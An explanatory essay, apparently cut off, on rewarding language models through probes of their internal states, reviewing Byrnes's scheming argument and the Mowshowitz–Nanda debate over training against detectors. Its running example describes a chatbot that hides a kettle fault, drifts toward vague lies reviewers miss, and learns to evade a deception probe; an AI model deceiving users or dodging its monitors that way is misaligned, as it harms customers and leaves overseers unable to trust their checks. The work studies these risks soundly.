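# Rewarding AI models for internal states instead of outputs, and what it teaches them

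## What it means to reward an internal state

A language model first learns to continue text. Its developer then trains it further to shape its behavior, mostly by scoring what it writes, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers have recently begun to score the numbers the model computes internally while it writes, too. A small detector estimates from those numbers whether a property such as deception, doubt or harmfulness is present, and the training rewards or penalizes the model accordingly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) gives the usual motive. Scoring outputs favors answers that look right, and a capable model may learn to produce them without acquiring the behavior they suggest. Faking could be harder if the score came from the model's internals. Other researchers fear that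 such training mostly makes the detector unreliable.

Suppose a company sells an electric kettle and runs a chatbot for its customers. The chatbot has access to a service bulletin reporting that the latch on the kettle's lid can fail. When a customer asks whether the kettle has any known faults, the chatbot says there are none. The company wants to stop this behavior, and it has a deception detector.

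### Activations and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, revises the list at each layer, and uses the final version to calculate probabilities for the next token. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. Its internal state is what the activations represent at a given moment. They might represent that the conversation is about a kettle, that the customer sounds worried, or that the current sentence is false.

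People can't read concepts directly from thousands of numbers, so researchers fit a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether a concept is present. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers collect texts, label each one for the concept, record the model's activations as it processes them, and fit a simple statistical model to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe, a common kind, gives a list of activations h the score z = w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are chosen to put examples with the concept above zero and the others below. For their harmfulness probes, Libon and colleagues used 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, and gave every token its reply's label. The kettle company would do the same with deceptive and honest replies to customers.

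The accuracy of such probes varies a lot between models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) used linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but they reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion and more than 90 percent on the reasoning versions of those models. They were most accurate on the middle layers. Deception could also be detected along many separate directions in the activations, from 20 in one small model to nearly 100 in larger ones, while a single linear probe uses only one.

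A high score from a "deception probe" shows less than the name suggests. According to *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a probe that predicts a concept across many contexts is evidence that the activations carry information about it. To support the stronger claim that the model uses this information, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the behavior changes too. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

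The probe may also have picked up the wrong concept. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave a model simple sums and a format instruction, such as putting the answer in square brackets. They paired a correct answer that broke the instruction with a wrong answer that obeyed it. They measured the probes by AUROC, a ranking score on which 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is exactly reversed. One lie detector, which earlier researchers had fitted on 129,776 replies, scored 0.032. It ranked nearly every wrong answer as more truthful than the correct one, probably because it tracked obedience to instructions, which usually goes together with honesty in a well-behaved model.

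More data of the same sort would not have helped, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains. If all the labeled examples come from settings where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, then "the true answer" and "the answer the task calls for" have identical labels, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In deceptive settings the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to exactly one. The solution is to include examples in which the two disagree. von Klinski and colleagues did this with questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, and their new probe passed the format test perfectly. They still expect other confusions to remain, and there is some evidence for this, since on one model an older probe passed all three of their special tests with near-perfect scores but failed badly on false statements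 by role-played characters.

### Reward, policy and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number for each (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns a sensible rule for when to heat, and such a rule is called a policy.

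For a language model, the action is usually a whole reply, and the policy is the model itself, viewed as a set of probabilities over replies to each prompt. Many developers train the model with a policy gradient, which makes replies that score above average more likely and the rest less likely.

Unchecked, this process can drift toward strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler), a charge for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this round of training. Training then maximizes

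average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the brake. The KL term averages, over the replies that the policy now gives, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under π₀. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives: the best policy gives a reply y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), with r as the reward.

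Suppose the chatbot starts out admitting the kettle's latch fault in 20 percent of its replies and denying it in 80 percent, and that an admission gets a reward of 1 and a denial gets 0. The best policy under the formula admits the fault about 40 percent of the time when β is 1, and about 93 percent of the time when β is 0.25. Because the formula multiplies each reply's starting probability, a reply that starts at zero stays at zero, however large its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers omit the penalty altogether.

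The formula includes the size of the reward but not the reason for it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) treats a reward as one number that combines several concept scores, including some the developer never meant to include. If the admissions that scored well were also the most apologetic, the chatbot may learn to apologize.

### An output, a state and a disposition

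The company could score the output, which is the sentence "there are no known faults." It could score the internal state, which is what the activations represent while the chatbot writes that sentence. Or it could care about a disposition, which is a tendency to act, reason or respond in a certain way across situations.

A model's output and its internal state don't always match. A chatbot that has never seen the bulletin and denies the fault makes a false statement but isn't being deceptive. The concept of deception may also be strongly active while a chatbot reads a customer's complaint that the company lies to people, even if the chatbot then replies honestly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between expressing a concept and relying on it. A model has to recognize harm to refuse a harmful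 request, so penalizing every internal trace of harmfulness could also damage its ability to recognize harm.

A disposition is a tendency that holds across situations. The chatbot has a disposition to be honest about faults only if it would also admit a toaster's faults, to an angry customer, when its instructions mention sales targets. A probe reads one state at a time, so researchers have to infer a disposition from many readings, taken in situations that differ in relevant ways.

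Researchers who measure dispositions by asking questions face the same task, and their precautions also apply to probes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests a single disposition, such as whether a model would accept being stopped by its operator, with 30 questions in six wordings each. The analysis treats the resulting 180 prompts as only 30 independent items, because answers to rewordings of one question tend to agree. Similarly, probe readings from a thousand versions of the kettle question would provide little evidence about other cases, such as toasters. Asking a model to describe itself doesn't replace this testing. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that models endorse thinking before acting but then often recommend impulsive actions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models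 are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) questions whether the psychological profiles that researchers have drawn up for these models describe anything stable.

The dependence also runs in the other direction, because the labels used to fit a deception probe rest on guesses about the model's dispositions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. It gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to change its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens doors, and one has to see what it does with a skeptical owner to get any evidence of which. Deciding whether a single chatbot reply is strategically deceptive likewise requires judging what the chatbot believes,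 what it is trying to achieve and what it would do in other circumstances. Any errors in those judgments carry over into the labels and then into the probe.

### How internals enter training

The simplest way is to add a probe score to the reward or subtract it. Bhalla and colleagues write the new reward as r − λs, where s is the score for the unwanted concept and λ sets its weight. If the chatbot's denial earns 1 for its friendly tone, the deception probe gives it 0.9 and λ is 2, the reward drops to −0.8 and denials become rarer. The training rule treats the score as a number attached to the reply and does not trace how the activations produced it. Prasad and colleagues used such a reward against hallucinations, the false claims that models make up. They trained probes to imitate the verdicts of a much more expensive grader, then rewarded a model for retracting or correcting its own doubtful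 statements. The reward combined the probe score with another model's ratings of whether the text was legible and to the point.

A developer can instead put the probe score into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The gradient, which is the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would lower the loss fastest, then passes back through the probe to the activations and the parameters that produced them. In the method of Libon and colleagues, the model writes replies and each token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z is its probe score. A token with a score of 2 adds 3, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. A KL term on ordinary requests protects the model's other abilities. The important difference from a reward is that the loss can fall without any change in the wording, because training acts directly on the activations. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing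 Toxicity* (2025) tried this method and also one closer to a reward, in which the probe decides which of two replies is preferred.

Researchers can also change the activations directly during training. In the best-known version, they add a vector for an unwanted trait, which can make the model learn less of that trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, computed a small open model's average activations over malicious replies and subtracted its average over benign ones. They added twice that difference at one layer while training the model on malicious advice, then removed it afterwards. The model then scored 33 out of 100 for malice, against 92 after the same training without the addition. According to Bhalla and colleagues, the added vector already accounts for the trait, so training does less to build it into the model. Inoculation prompting, which openly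 asks for the bad behavior in the prompt during training, can have a similar effect. In these methods, researchers supply the internal state from outside rather than rewarding it.

With either kind of score, it also matters whose activations the probe reads. They may belong to the model in training. They may instead belong to a frozen copy, an unchanged copy of the starting model that reads the text the trained model writes, and Prasad and colleagues chose this for their rewards. Fel and colleagues add the possibility of a separate model altogether. With a frozen copy, the kettle chatbot can affect its score only through its words. Strictly speaking, such a reward falls on a state of the reader and not of the writer, and it sits closer to ordinary scoring of outputs than the phrase "rewarding internal states" implies. When the probe reads the model in training, each update can change the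 score of the very same sentence. (A frozen copy is a different thing from a frozen probe, whose weights w and b stay fixed while the model changes. Libon and colleagues compare frozen probes with probes that they refit after every update.)

### Where the views divide

Suppose the company trains its chatbot against the deception probe and the scores fall. The chatbot may have become honest about faults in general, or only about kettles in conversations like those in the training set. It may still deny the fault without setting off the probe, which is concealment. Or it may have learned to direct its processing away from the bulletin whenever a customer asks about faults, so that the denial no longer registers as deceptive. That would be self-manipulation, which means bringing oneself into a rewarded state by indirect means rather than in response to reasons for being in that state. The probe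 score is low in all four cases. To tell them apart, the company needs a held-out check, which is a measure of the chatbot's conduct or motives that the company never used in training.

Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. Some argue that rewarding behavior alone already teaches models concealment, which would be a reason to train on their internal states. Others would keep internal states out of training so that at least one detector stays trustworthy. Philosophers have long disputed whether a reward for an attitude can produce that attitude, a debate that goes back to Gregory Kavka's puzzle about a prize for merely intending to drink a toxin. Experiments could test whether a model can change its internal states on request, what exactly a training step alters, whether the resulting honesty extends to situations that nobody scored, and whether the probe still works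 after training.

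## The view that rewarding only behaviour teaches concealment

One argument for rewarding internal states is that if training rewards only behavior, a capable enough system will learn to behave well only where someone might catch it behaving badly. Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes this argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025).

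### Behaviorist rewards

Byrnes calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that, in caricature, studied only behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. Video game points are one example. Another is the score used to train language models from human feedback, which a second model, trained on examples of good and bad replies, assigns to the text of each reply. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the system is thinking. These are rare in reinforcement learning research. Byrnes's main examples are curiosity rewards and, outside computing, the drives behind much of human social life.

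By this definition, some training with probes is still behaviorist. When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, as in Prasad and colleagues' work, the reward depends only on the words of the reply, so Byrnes's argument applies to it as well as to ordinary grading. The argument excludes only probes that read the model being trained.

### From lying to getting caught lying

Byrnes predicts scheming, by which he means pretending to be cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. A system that never finds such a chance, and so never misbehaves, still counts as scheming, because his claim is about what the system would do if it were sure of getting away with it.

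Suppose the kettle company gives its chatbot a reward of 1 for a reply that leaves the customer content, and 0.4 for admitting the fault, which customers like less. Reviewers read the transcripts and subtract 2 whenever they catch a false denial. The company intends this as a penalty for lying, but it applies only when a reviewer notices the lie, so the chatbot gets the same rewards as if the company had intended to penalize getting caught.

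If reviewers catch a certain kind of denial with probability d, its average reward is 1 − 2d, which is higher than the reward for an honest admission whenever d is below 0.3. Reviewers catch a flat "there are no known faults" nine times in ten, so its average reward is −0.8 and it disappears during training. They catch a vaguer reply, that every kettle passes a safety inspection before it ships, only one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.8 and it becomes more common. Raising the penalty from 2 to 20 lowers the threshold to 0.03 but doesn't remove it.

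Byrnes argues that a system can't learn to follow a rule without sometimes breaking it, and that nobody can catch every violation, especially subtle, borderline ones. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, while it consistently reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them." Over time, he argues, the system becomes motivated by the second rule.

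Byrnes still has to explain how small undetected violations would lead to a desire for large ones. Part of his answer is that an escaped copy of the system, with its own money and computers, would help with almost anything a reward might measure. A system trying to write a great scientific paper, for example, could have the copy run extra experiments or hire ghostwriters. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy. He also describes a gradual progression from flattery to manipulation to mind control, though he gave this argument less weight after a commenter criticized it.

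The argument could fail if reviewers caught every kind of denial more than 30 percent of the time, the threshold in the kettle example, because no denial would then increase the expected reward. The rewards would fit "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" equally well. Byrnes accepts that a preference for simple rules might then determine which one the system learns, but he doesn't expect this case to arise, because the system will have learned first-hand that hidden violations are rewarded. He also doesn't think an exception for undetected lies is too complicated to learn, since game-playing programs already handle rules like "avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man, except when they turn blue."

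A commenter on the essay argued that the AI assistants that help with the reviewing needn't be perfect, only good enough that the system in training can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes replied with a comparison to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and decides he'd like to go to outer space. It is trivial to keep the child out of space but very hard to keep him from wanting to go, because someone would have to follow him around and stop him from ever climbing a hill or a tree. In the same way, a few trivial violations that go unpunished could make a system want to commit much bigger ones.

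This doesn't fully answer the objection. The child gets his thrill on every climb, whereas the commenter is describing a system for which breaking the rules isn't rewarding on average. Byrnes is right only if the system can tell in advance which violations will go unnoticed, and so learn from those separately.

### The prisoner and the scone

Two of Byrnes's examples concern honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave that end in a penalty. He recommends them as a check. They might also deter a system that can't tell them from real opportunities, but he denies that they would change what the system wants.

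Suppose a prisoner has tried to escape several times, and the guards have caught him and punished him harshly each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. If the punishments had removed his wish to escape, he would stay in the empty prison and wait for the police to lock him up again. Byrnes calls this prediction absurd, which seems right.

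But the prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him. The example shows that punishment can leave an existing wish intact, which refutes the idea that honeypots must work. It doesn't show that inconsistent punishment creates a wish to break rules. In the chatbot, that wish would have to come from another part of its training, such as the reward for satisfying customers.

The scone example suggests how this could happen. Byrnes likes good scones, and when he buys a lousy one, he learns that this particular scone was lousy, not that there are no good scones. The next day, in another shop, he might look closely at the texture before he buys. By analogy, a system penalised for falling for a honeypot corrects its belief about which violations go unnoticed but still prefers unnoticed violations.

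If that's right, it also strengthens his answer on imperfect reviewers. Each penalty teaches the chatbot to sort its denials into narrower kinds, which makes it more likely that reviewers catch at least one kind less than 30 percent of the time. Reviewers may therefore need to be more accurate when a chatbot can make finer distinctions. The size of this effect depends on how much information the system has about its reviewers, and Byrnes is thinking of systems that have a great deal.

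### Which systems the argument covers

Byrnes writes mainly about what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a future system that would invent technologies and carry out complex projects using the kind of learning he attributes to the human brain. It would build a model of the world, use it to predict where different plans would lead, and choose between them by a learned sense of what is good or bad. Rewards would shape that sense, and foresight would let the system act on it in new situations.

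In another exchange under the essay, a commenter argued that training rewards only behaviour that gets results within some limited period, so a slow scheme for gaining power would never be rewarded. Byrnes answered that people can plan further ahead than the periods over which they have been rewarded, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a career plan that covers thirty years.

He says the argument would apply equally to future language models if their competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he doesn't think is true of current models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he attributes current models' abilities almost entirely to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue human text. A model that imitates people who aren't ruthless won't be ruthless by default. Reinforcement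 learning doesn't tie a model to human behaviour in this way, and he writes that enough of it turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying."

A reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, which should make Byrnes less sure where the models' abilities come from. If the reader is right, then by Byrnes's own reasoning, more of his argument applies to language models. The reader also suggested that an optimist might respond that a model built on human imitation could keep humanlike goals even as further training made it better at pursuing them. Byrnes expects further training to dilute whatever good tendencies the model took from human text, but others in the discussion thought continued training on good character could prevent this.

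This argument rests on reasoning about algorithms and comparisons with people rather than experiments. Byrnes says there is no direct evidence either way about systems that don't exist yet. He notes that models trained on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated, but he doesn't count the lies of OpenAI's o3 as an example of what he fears, because they are obvious and developers know how to train away obvious misbehavior. The failure he has in mind would be hard to observe almost by definition.

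### Rewards that arise from a thought

Many people follow rules even when nobody is watching, which is awkward for Byrnes because he believes that the brain also learns from rewards. *Social drives 1* describes a built-in reward function on which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things count as good or bad. If rewards teach machines to scheme, he has to explain why they don't teach people to do the same.

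Byrnes answers that some human rewards aren't behaviorist. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a part that genes specify, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. He places the social instincts, which give rise to compassion and norm-following, in the second part. To work, these instincts have to respond to what the learning part currently represents. Byrnes compares this to a rudimentary form of interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers mean.

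A person can therefore get a reward just by thinking. *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of someone important who said something confusing to you an hour ago. You suddenly realize it was a compliment, and the realization feels good now, although nothing has happened in the outside world.

Byrnes uses a spider to explain how this could work. Genes can build a detector that triggers a penalty when a big spider is in plain view, but they can't build one for a spider you only have reason to believe is nearby. If the penalty came only from seeing a spider, you could close your eyes and feel better, and you'd soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. So he proposes that the brain also trains a predictor, which learns what tends to go with the sight of a spider and feeds into the reward. The thought of a hidden spider is similar enough to the thought of a visible one to set off the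 predictor, and the lesson doesn't fade because the penalty that follows is real.

Byrnes applies the same idea to compassion. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers you a button that puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien, so distant that no signal could ever pass between you, and saves 100,000 people from contracting HIV. You press it. Over the following days the offers get worse, until the button would vaporize a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and earn your spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever know. Byrnes would refuse, and he thinks this is because thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers a penalty in his brain as real as the one from stubbing his toe. An AI in a laboratory that breaks a rule unnoticed gets no such penalty if its reward is behaviorist.

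Experience doesn't wear this compassion away, even though betraying absent people so often benefits the betrayer. Byrnes suggests this is because the brain updates its detector for other people only when it has direct evidence of a person, such as a face or a voice. At other times the detector stops learning but keeps running, so the thought of a distant friend in pain still sets it off. He calls this account oversimplified, and it remains a hypothesis about the brain. If it's roughly right, it describes a reward on internal states that produces real concern for others, at least in many people and much of the time.

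### The same flaw in rewards on internal states

A reader of the original essay asked whether the argument applies just as well to any imperfect reward on internal states. A system could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and training would then again reward it for following the rules unless it can get away with breaking them.

The kettle example supports the reader. If a probe that reads the chatbot's activations replaces the human reviewers, and d is the chance that it fires, denial still earns more reward on average whenever d is below 0.3. A probe might catch lies that look honest on the page, which would be a gain, but it would have to catch every kind of lie often enough to remove that advantage.

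Byrnes conceded that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some non-behaviorist rewards, including curiosity. A system gets a curiosity reward for encountering something new to it, so the amount depends on what the system already knows as well as on what it does. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), he argues that such a reward makes a powerful system more dangerous. A system curious enough about patterns in the digits of π might cover the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits. He thinks developers may need curiosity to build a powerful system and could switch it off later, but finding the right moment might take trial and error with systems that are trying to deceive them.

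The same text calls non-behaviorist rewards "our only hope," but adds that many plans of this kind will fail. Curiosity shows why a reward that reads the inside of a system must also target the right internal state and keep tracking it as training goes on.

Byrnes addresses the tracking problem in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He holds that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to reward. In his simplified model, a desire is a linear score on beliefs, much like a probe. An internal detector reads the beliefs and affects the reward, which changes only the desires. Training therefore doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form the detector would miss.

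A week after publishing, he added a footnote that partly retracts this. A system might already have two plans for deceiving, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, the reward will make that plan more frequent. The system could also reach such a plan gradually, through plans that partly avoid the alarm and earn a little more reward each time. He still thinks the separation helps, because the reward can't directly create a plan that avoids the alarm. But it can select one the system already has, as happened with the vaguely worded denials.

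Byrnes doesn't think the human version is very robust either. People can collect internal rewards by directing their attention. He describes pride as the small reward that comes from imagining how one looks to admired friends, and he guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. People can avoid internal penalties in the same way. In the discussion under the 2026 essay, he conjectures that some autistic adults find their innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and have learned since childhood to steer their attention away from whatever sets it off. They may know that someone is angry with them without having the usual reaction. He offers no data for this, and it may be wrong about autism. The possibility still matters here because the person's belief would stay accurate while they learned to keep it from triggering the penalty, which would be self-manipulation rather than a change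 in motives.

Language models lack even the partial protection that Byrnes sees in the brain, because their beliefs and desires aren't stored separately or learned in different ways. Although he argues against behaviorist rewards, he thinks straightforwardly training today's language models on readings of their internal states is almost certainly a very bad idea.

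## Whether internals should be kept out of training

Many people in AI safety share Byrnes's worry about today's language models. They think developers should never train a model on readings of its internal states, a practice they call "the most forbidden technique." Others have the same worry but would allow such training under certain conditions, and some of them are already working on it. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a company that trains on one detector can still trust the others.

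### The strict rule

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stated the strictest form of the rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). A model produces an output X by a method M, and a developer analyzes M with a technique T. The developer may train on X, but never on M or T. Under this rule, the kettle company could score what its chatbot tells customers, but couldn't put the deception probe's readings into the reward. The company needs the probe to check whether the chatbot is deceiving people, and training on it would favor any deception that the probe can't detect.

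Mowshowitz was responding to research on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that heavy training against bad intentions in this text can teach a model to stop writing them down while it continues to misbehave. Mowshowitz had expected this, and he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The finding is about written text, so it supports a rule about activations only by analogy.

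Mowshowitz also thinks that good behavior is easier for a model to learn than fooling the detector. A model would therefore improve at first and learn to fool the detector only under further training pressure. If he's right, a short trial could end before that happens and look like a success.

His rule is hard to follow, because a detector can influence a model without entering its reward. Engineers may look at the detector's results and rewrite the training examples, or keep whichever version of the model scores best. Mowshowitz quotes a joke about this in the style of the Frog and Toad children's books. Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients, so training can't act on it. Toad says there is still selection pressure, and Frog admits this. Mowshowitz thinks each use of the results makes the detector somewhat less reliable, so developers should choose those uses carefully.

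Even keeping internals out of training entirely might not be enough to keep deception visible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, warned that a smart enough deceptive model could leave its deception out of its chain of thought without being trained to. This may not apply to activations, since a model doesn't select them the way it selects words.

### Why a check loses its value

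Suppose the company's usual training produces an honest chatbot half the time and a deceptive one otherwise. The probe flags 90 percent of the deceptive chatbots and 5 percent of the honest ones. Bayes's rule gives the odds that a chatbot with a clean reading is honest:

odds after = odds before × P(clean | honest) / P(clean | deceptive).

The fraction is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so a clean reading turns even odds into 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90 percent that the chatbot is honest. If the company trains against the probe until the readings are clean, honest and deceptive chatbots both pass. The fraction is then 1, and a clean reading doesn't help the company tell which kind it has. The training may well have made honesty more likely, but the company needs some other way to find out.

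Toad's selection pressure is weaker than this but can still do harm. Suppose the company never trains on the probe but tests each new chatbot and releases the first one that passes. If half of its chatbots are honest, about 90 percent of those that pass are honest too. If only one in a hundred is honest, only about 9 percent of those that pass are honest, so the company will probably release a deceptive one.

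Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed a narrower rule. Developers may train on some measures of good behavior, including internal ones, if they keep another in reserve and never train on it or on anything remotely similar. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Kokotajlo says the main benefit of leaving the chain of thought alone is scientific, because researchers can study how a model's training and written specification shape its thinking. For that, they need to keep at least one measure out of training, but not all of them.

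### The case for using internals

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends research on training models with their internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, published early in 2026. He doesn't know whether using such training on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and he thinks researchers should find out.

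Nanda starts from the fact that every training signal is a proxy. The company wants an honest chatbot, but it can only reward replies that its reviewers judge to be honest, and Byrnes has shown how much honest replies and replies judged honest can differ. Nanda says developers currently consider training on behavior fine and training on the chain of thought bad, and mostly ignore internals. He sees no fundamental reason to treat internals more strictly than behavior, and suspects an "isolated demand for rigor," a standard applied to one practice but not to the others.

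A commenter on the essay replied that there is a reason to keep internals out of training. A model's behavior comes from its reasoning, which comes from its activations. A company that trains on behavior can still check the written reasoning and then the activations. If it trains on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, it has nothing further back to check, and the problem may remain without being visible in the activations.

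Nanda replied that "internals" covers many things. If training defeats linear probes, more complex probes may still work. So may activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Even if probes for one concept fail, probes for others may survive. He accepted that all of these might be fragile. But he pointed out that final answers and chains of thought are also similar, since both are text written by a model, yet researchers found a big difference between training on one and training on the other.

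The commenter is right that there is nowhere left to look after activations, but as Nanda replied, they can be examined in more than one way. That answers the commenter only if the different methods don't all fail together, and neither he nor the commenter had evidence about that.

Nanda next argues that some goals are easier to specify internally. Suppose two chatbots admit the latch fault to a tester in identical words. One would admit it to anybody, while the other admits it only because it has recognized the test. Scoring their outputs can't distinguish them, but reading their internal states might. Nanda would like to be able to ask whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

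These are also the questions for which a company most needs an independent check. Making a model safe may be the most valuable reason to train on internals, but Nanda guesses that it would damage audits much more than training on them to improve ordinary abilities, such as writing tidier code or adapting to a user's language.

In the kettle example, a clean reading from the probe would multiply the odds of honesty by 9.5, and the company gives up that reading if it trains on the probe. Suppose the training raises the share of honest chatbots from 50 to 80 percent. That multiplies the odds by only 4, so the company would have done better to keep the probe as a check. But suppose Byrnes is right that ordinary training rarely produces honesty, and only 5 percent of chatbots are honest to begin with. A clean reading would then raise the probability of honesty to 33 percent. If training on the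 probe raised it to 50 percent, multiplying the odds by 19, training would look like the better use of the probe.

Even in that case, the check would flag about six chatbots in seven. The company would learn that its usual methods were failing, which it can't learn from training.

### The easiest path

Nanda also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to reduce the loss, generally takes the path of least resistance. Suppose the company rewards its chatbot for selling kettles and penalizes it when the probe registers deception. If customers refuse to buy a kettle with a known fault, the chatbot can do well only by deceiving them without setting off the probe, so the probe has to withstand a lot of pressure. If customers buy just as readily when the chatbot admits the fault and offers a free replacement latch, it can do well by being honest. The probe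 then only has to be harder to evade than honest selling is to learn, which Nanda calls a much lower bar.

He therefore expects these methods to work best for shaping how a model generalizes from its training data. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior becomes malicious in unrelated situations. The training data reward only the narrow behavior, so a developer can block the rest with little loss of reward. Nanda worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training, and he says it works to some extent.

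Mowshowitz also believes that training finds the easy solution first, but he expects the pressure to continue until training finds the harder one. The pressure should continue only if the model could still gain from the harder solution. If the chatbot sells slightly more kettles by lying, the reward continues to favor lies that the probe misses, however long the chatbot has been honest.

### Fixed and refitted probes

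The threat to audits also depends on whether the developer updates the probe during training. A fixed probe measures deception along one direction in the chatbot's activations. The activations may shift so that this probe no longer detects deception, but a new probe fitted after training might still detect it. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, such a shift evades detection only briefly. Training then favors representations of deception that no probe of this kind can detect, which worries Nanda more than losing a single fixed probe. He admits that refitting would probably also make the training more effective.

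When another researcher described the chain-of-thought result as a warning about monitors that stay the same throughout training, Mowshowitz commented that a changing monitor should produce essentially the same effect.

A commenter on Nanda's essay argued that if a chatbot's representation of deception has shifted once and a refitted probe has found it again, that is a reason to expect more shifts, but not a reason to expect one that would put deception beyond the reach of every linear probe. Nanda answered that each round of refitting adds to the pressure against being readable at all. This explains why the risk would accumulate, but not how large it is. Over 50 refits, the chance of the deception becoming permanently unreadable would be 64 percent if each refit carried a 2 percent chance, but half a percent if each carried a chance of one in ten thousand.

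They also disagreed about how the probe should enter training. Nanda was less concerned about adding a probe score to the reward than about putting it in the loss, because with a reward no gradient passes through the probe to steer the model toward defeating it. Another participant guessed that the reward would be worse, because a gradient through one probe would probably teach the model to defeat only that probe, while a model trained on rewards might learn to avoid probes in general. Nanda said he would rather see experiments than argue about it.

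The same discussion compared probes to the reward models that developers use to train on human feedback. These often compute their score with a linear function of a network's final activations, so they are already a kind of probe, and they haven't obviously ruined interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network that reads the finished text, so the comparison supports using probes on a frozen copy more than using them on the model being trained.

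### Not fighting gradient descent

Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, has ambitious plans for this kind of training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), he compares current methods to guesswork, because developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and train again. He would like to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts it keeps.

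McGrath's example is a text that solves simple math problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at math and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, McGrath uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with a direction and a label such as "pirate speech." For each token, he takes the inner product of a feature's direction with the gradient and multiplies it by the feature's activation. The average over the text estimates how much training on it would change that feature. For the pirate text, the features included math and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So."

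McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because training on the texts still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. He calls this fighting gradient descent. One method that inspired his alternative is to add a trait vector during training and then remove it. Adding a pirate vector would put less pressure on the model to learn the voice from the texts, so the developer would have less learning to prevent.

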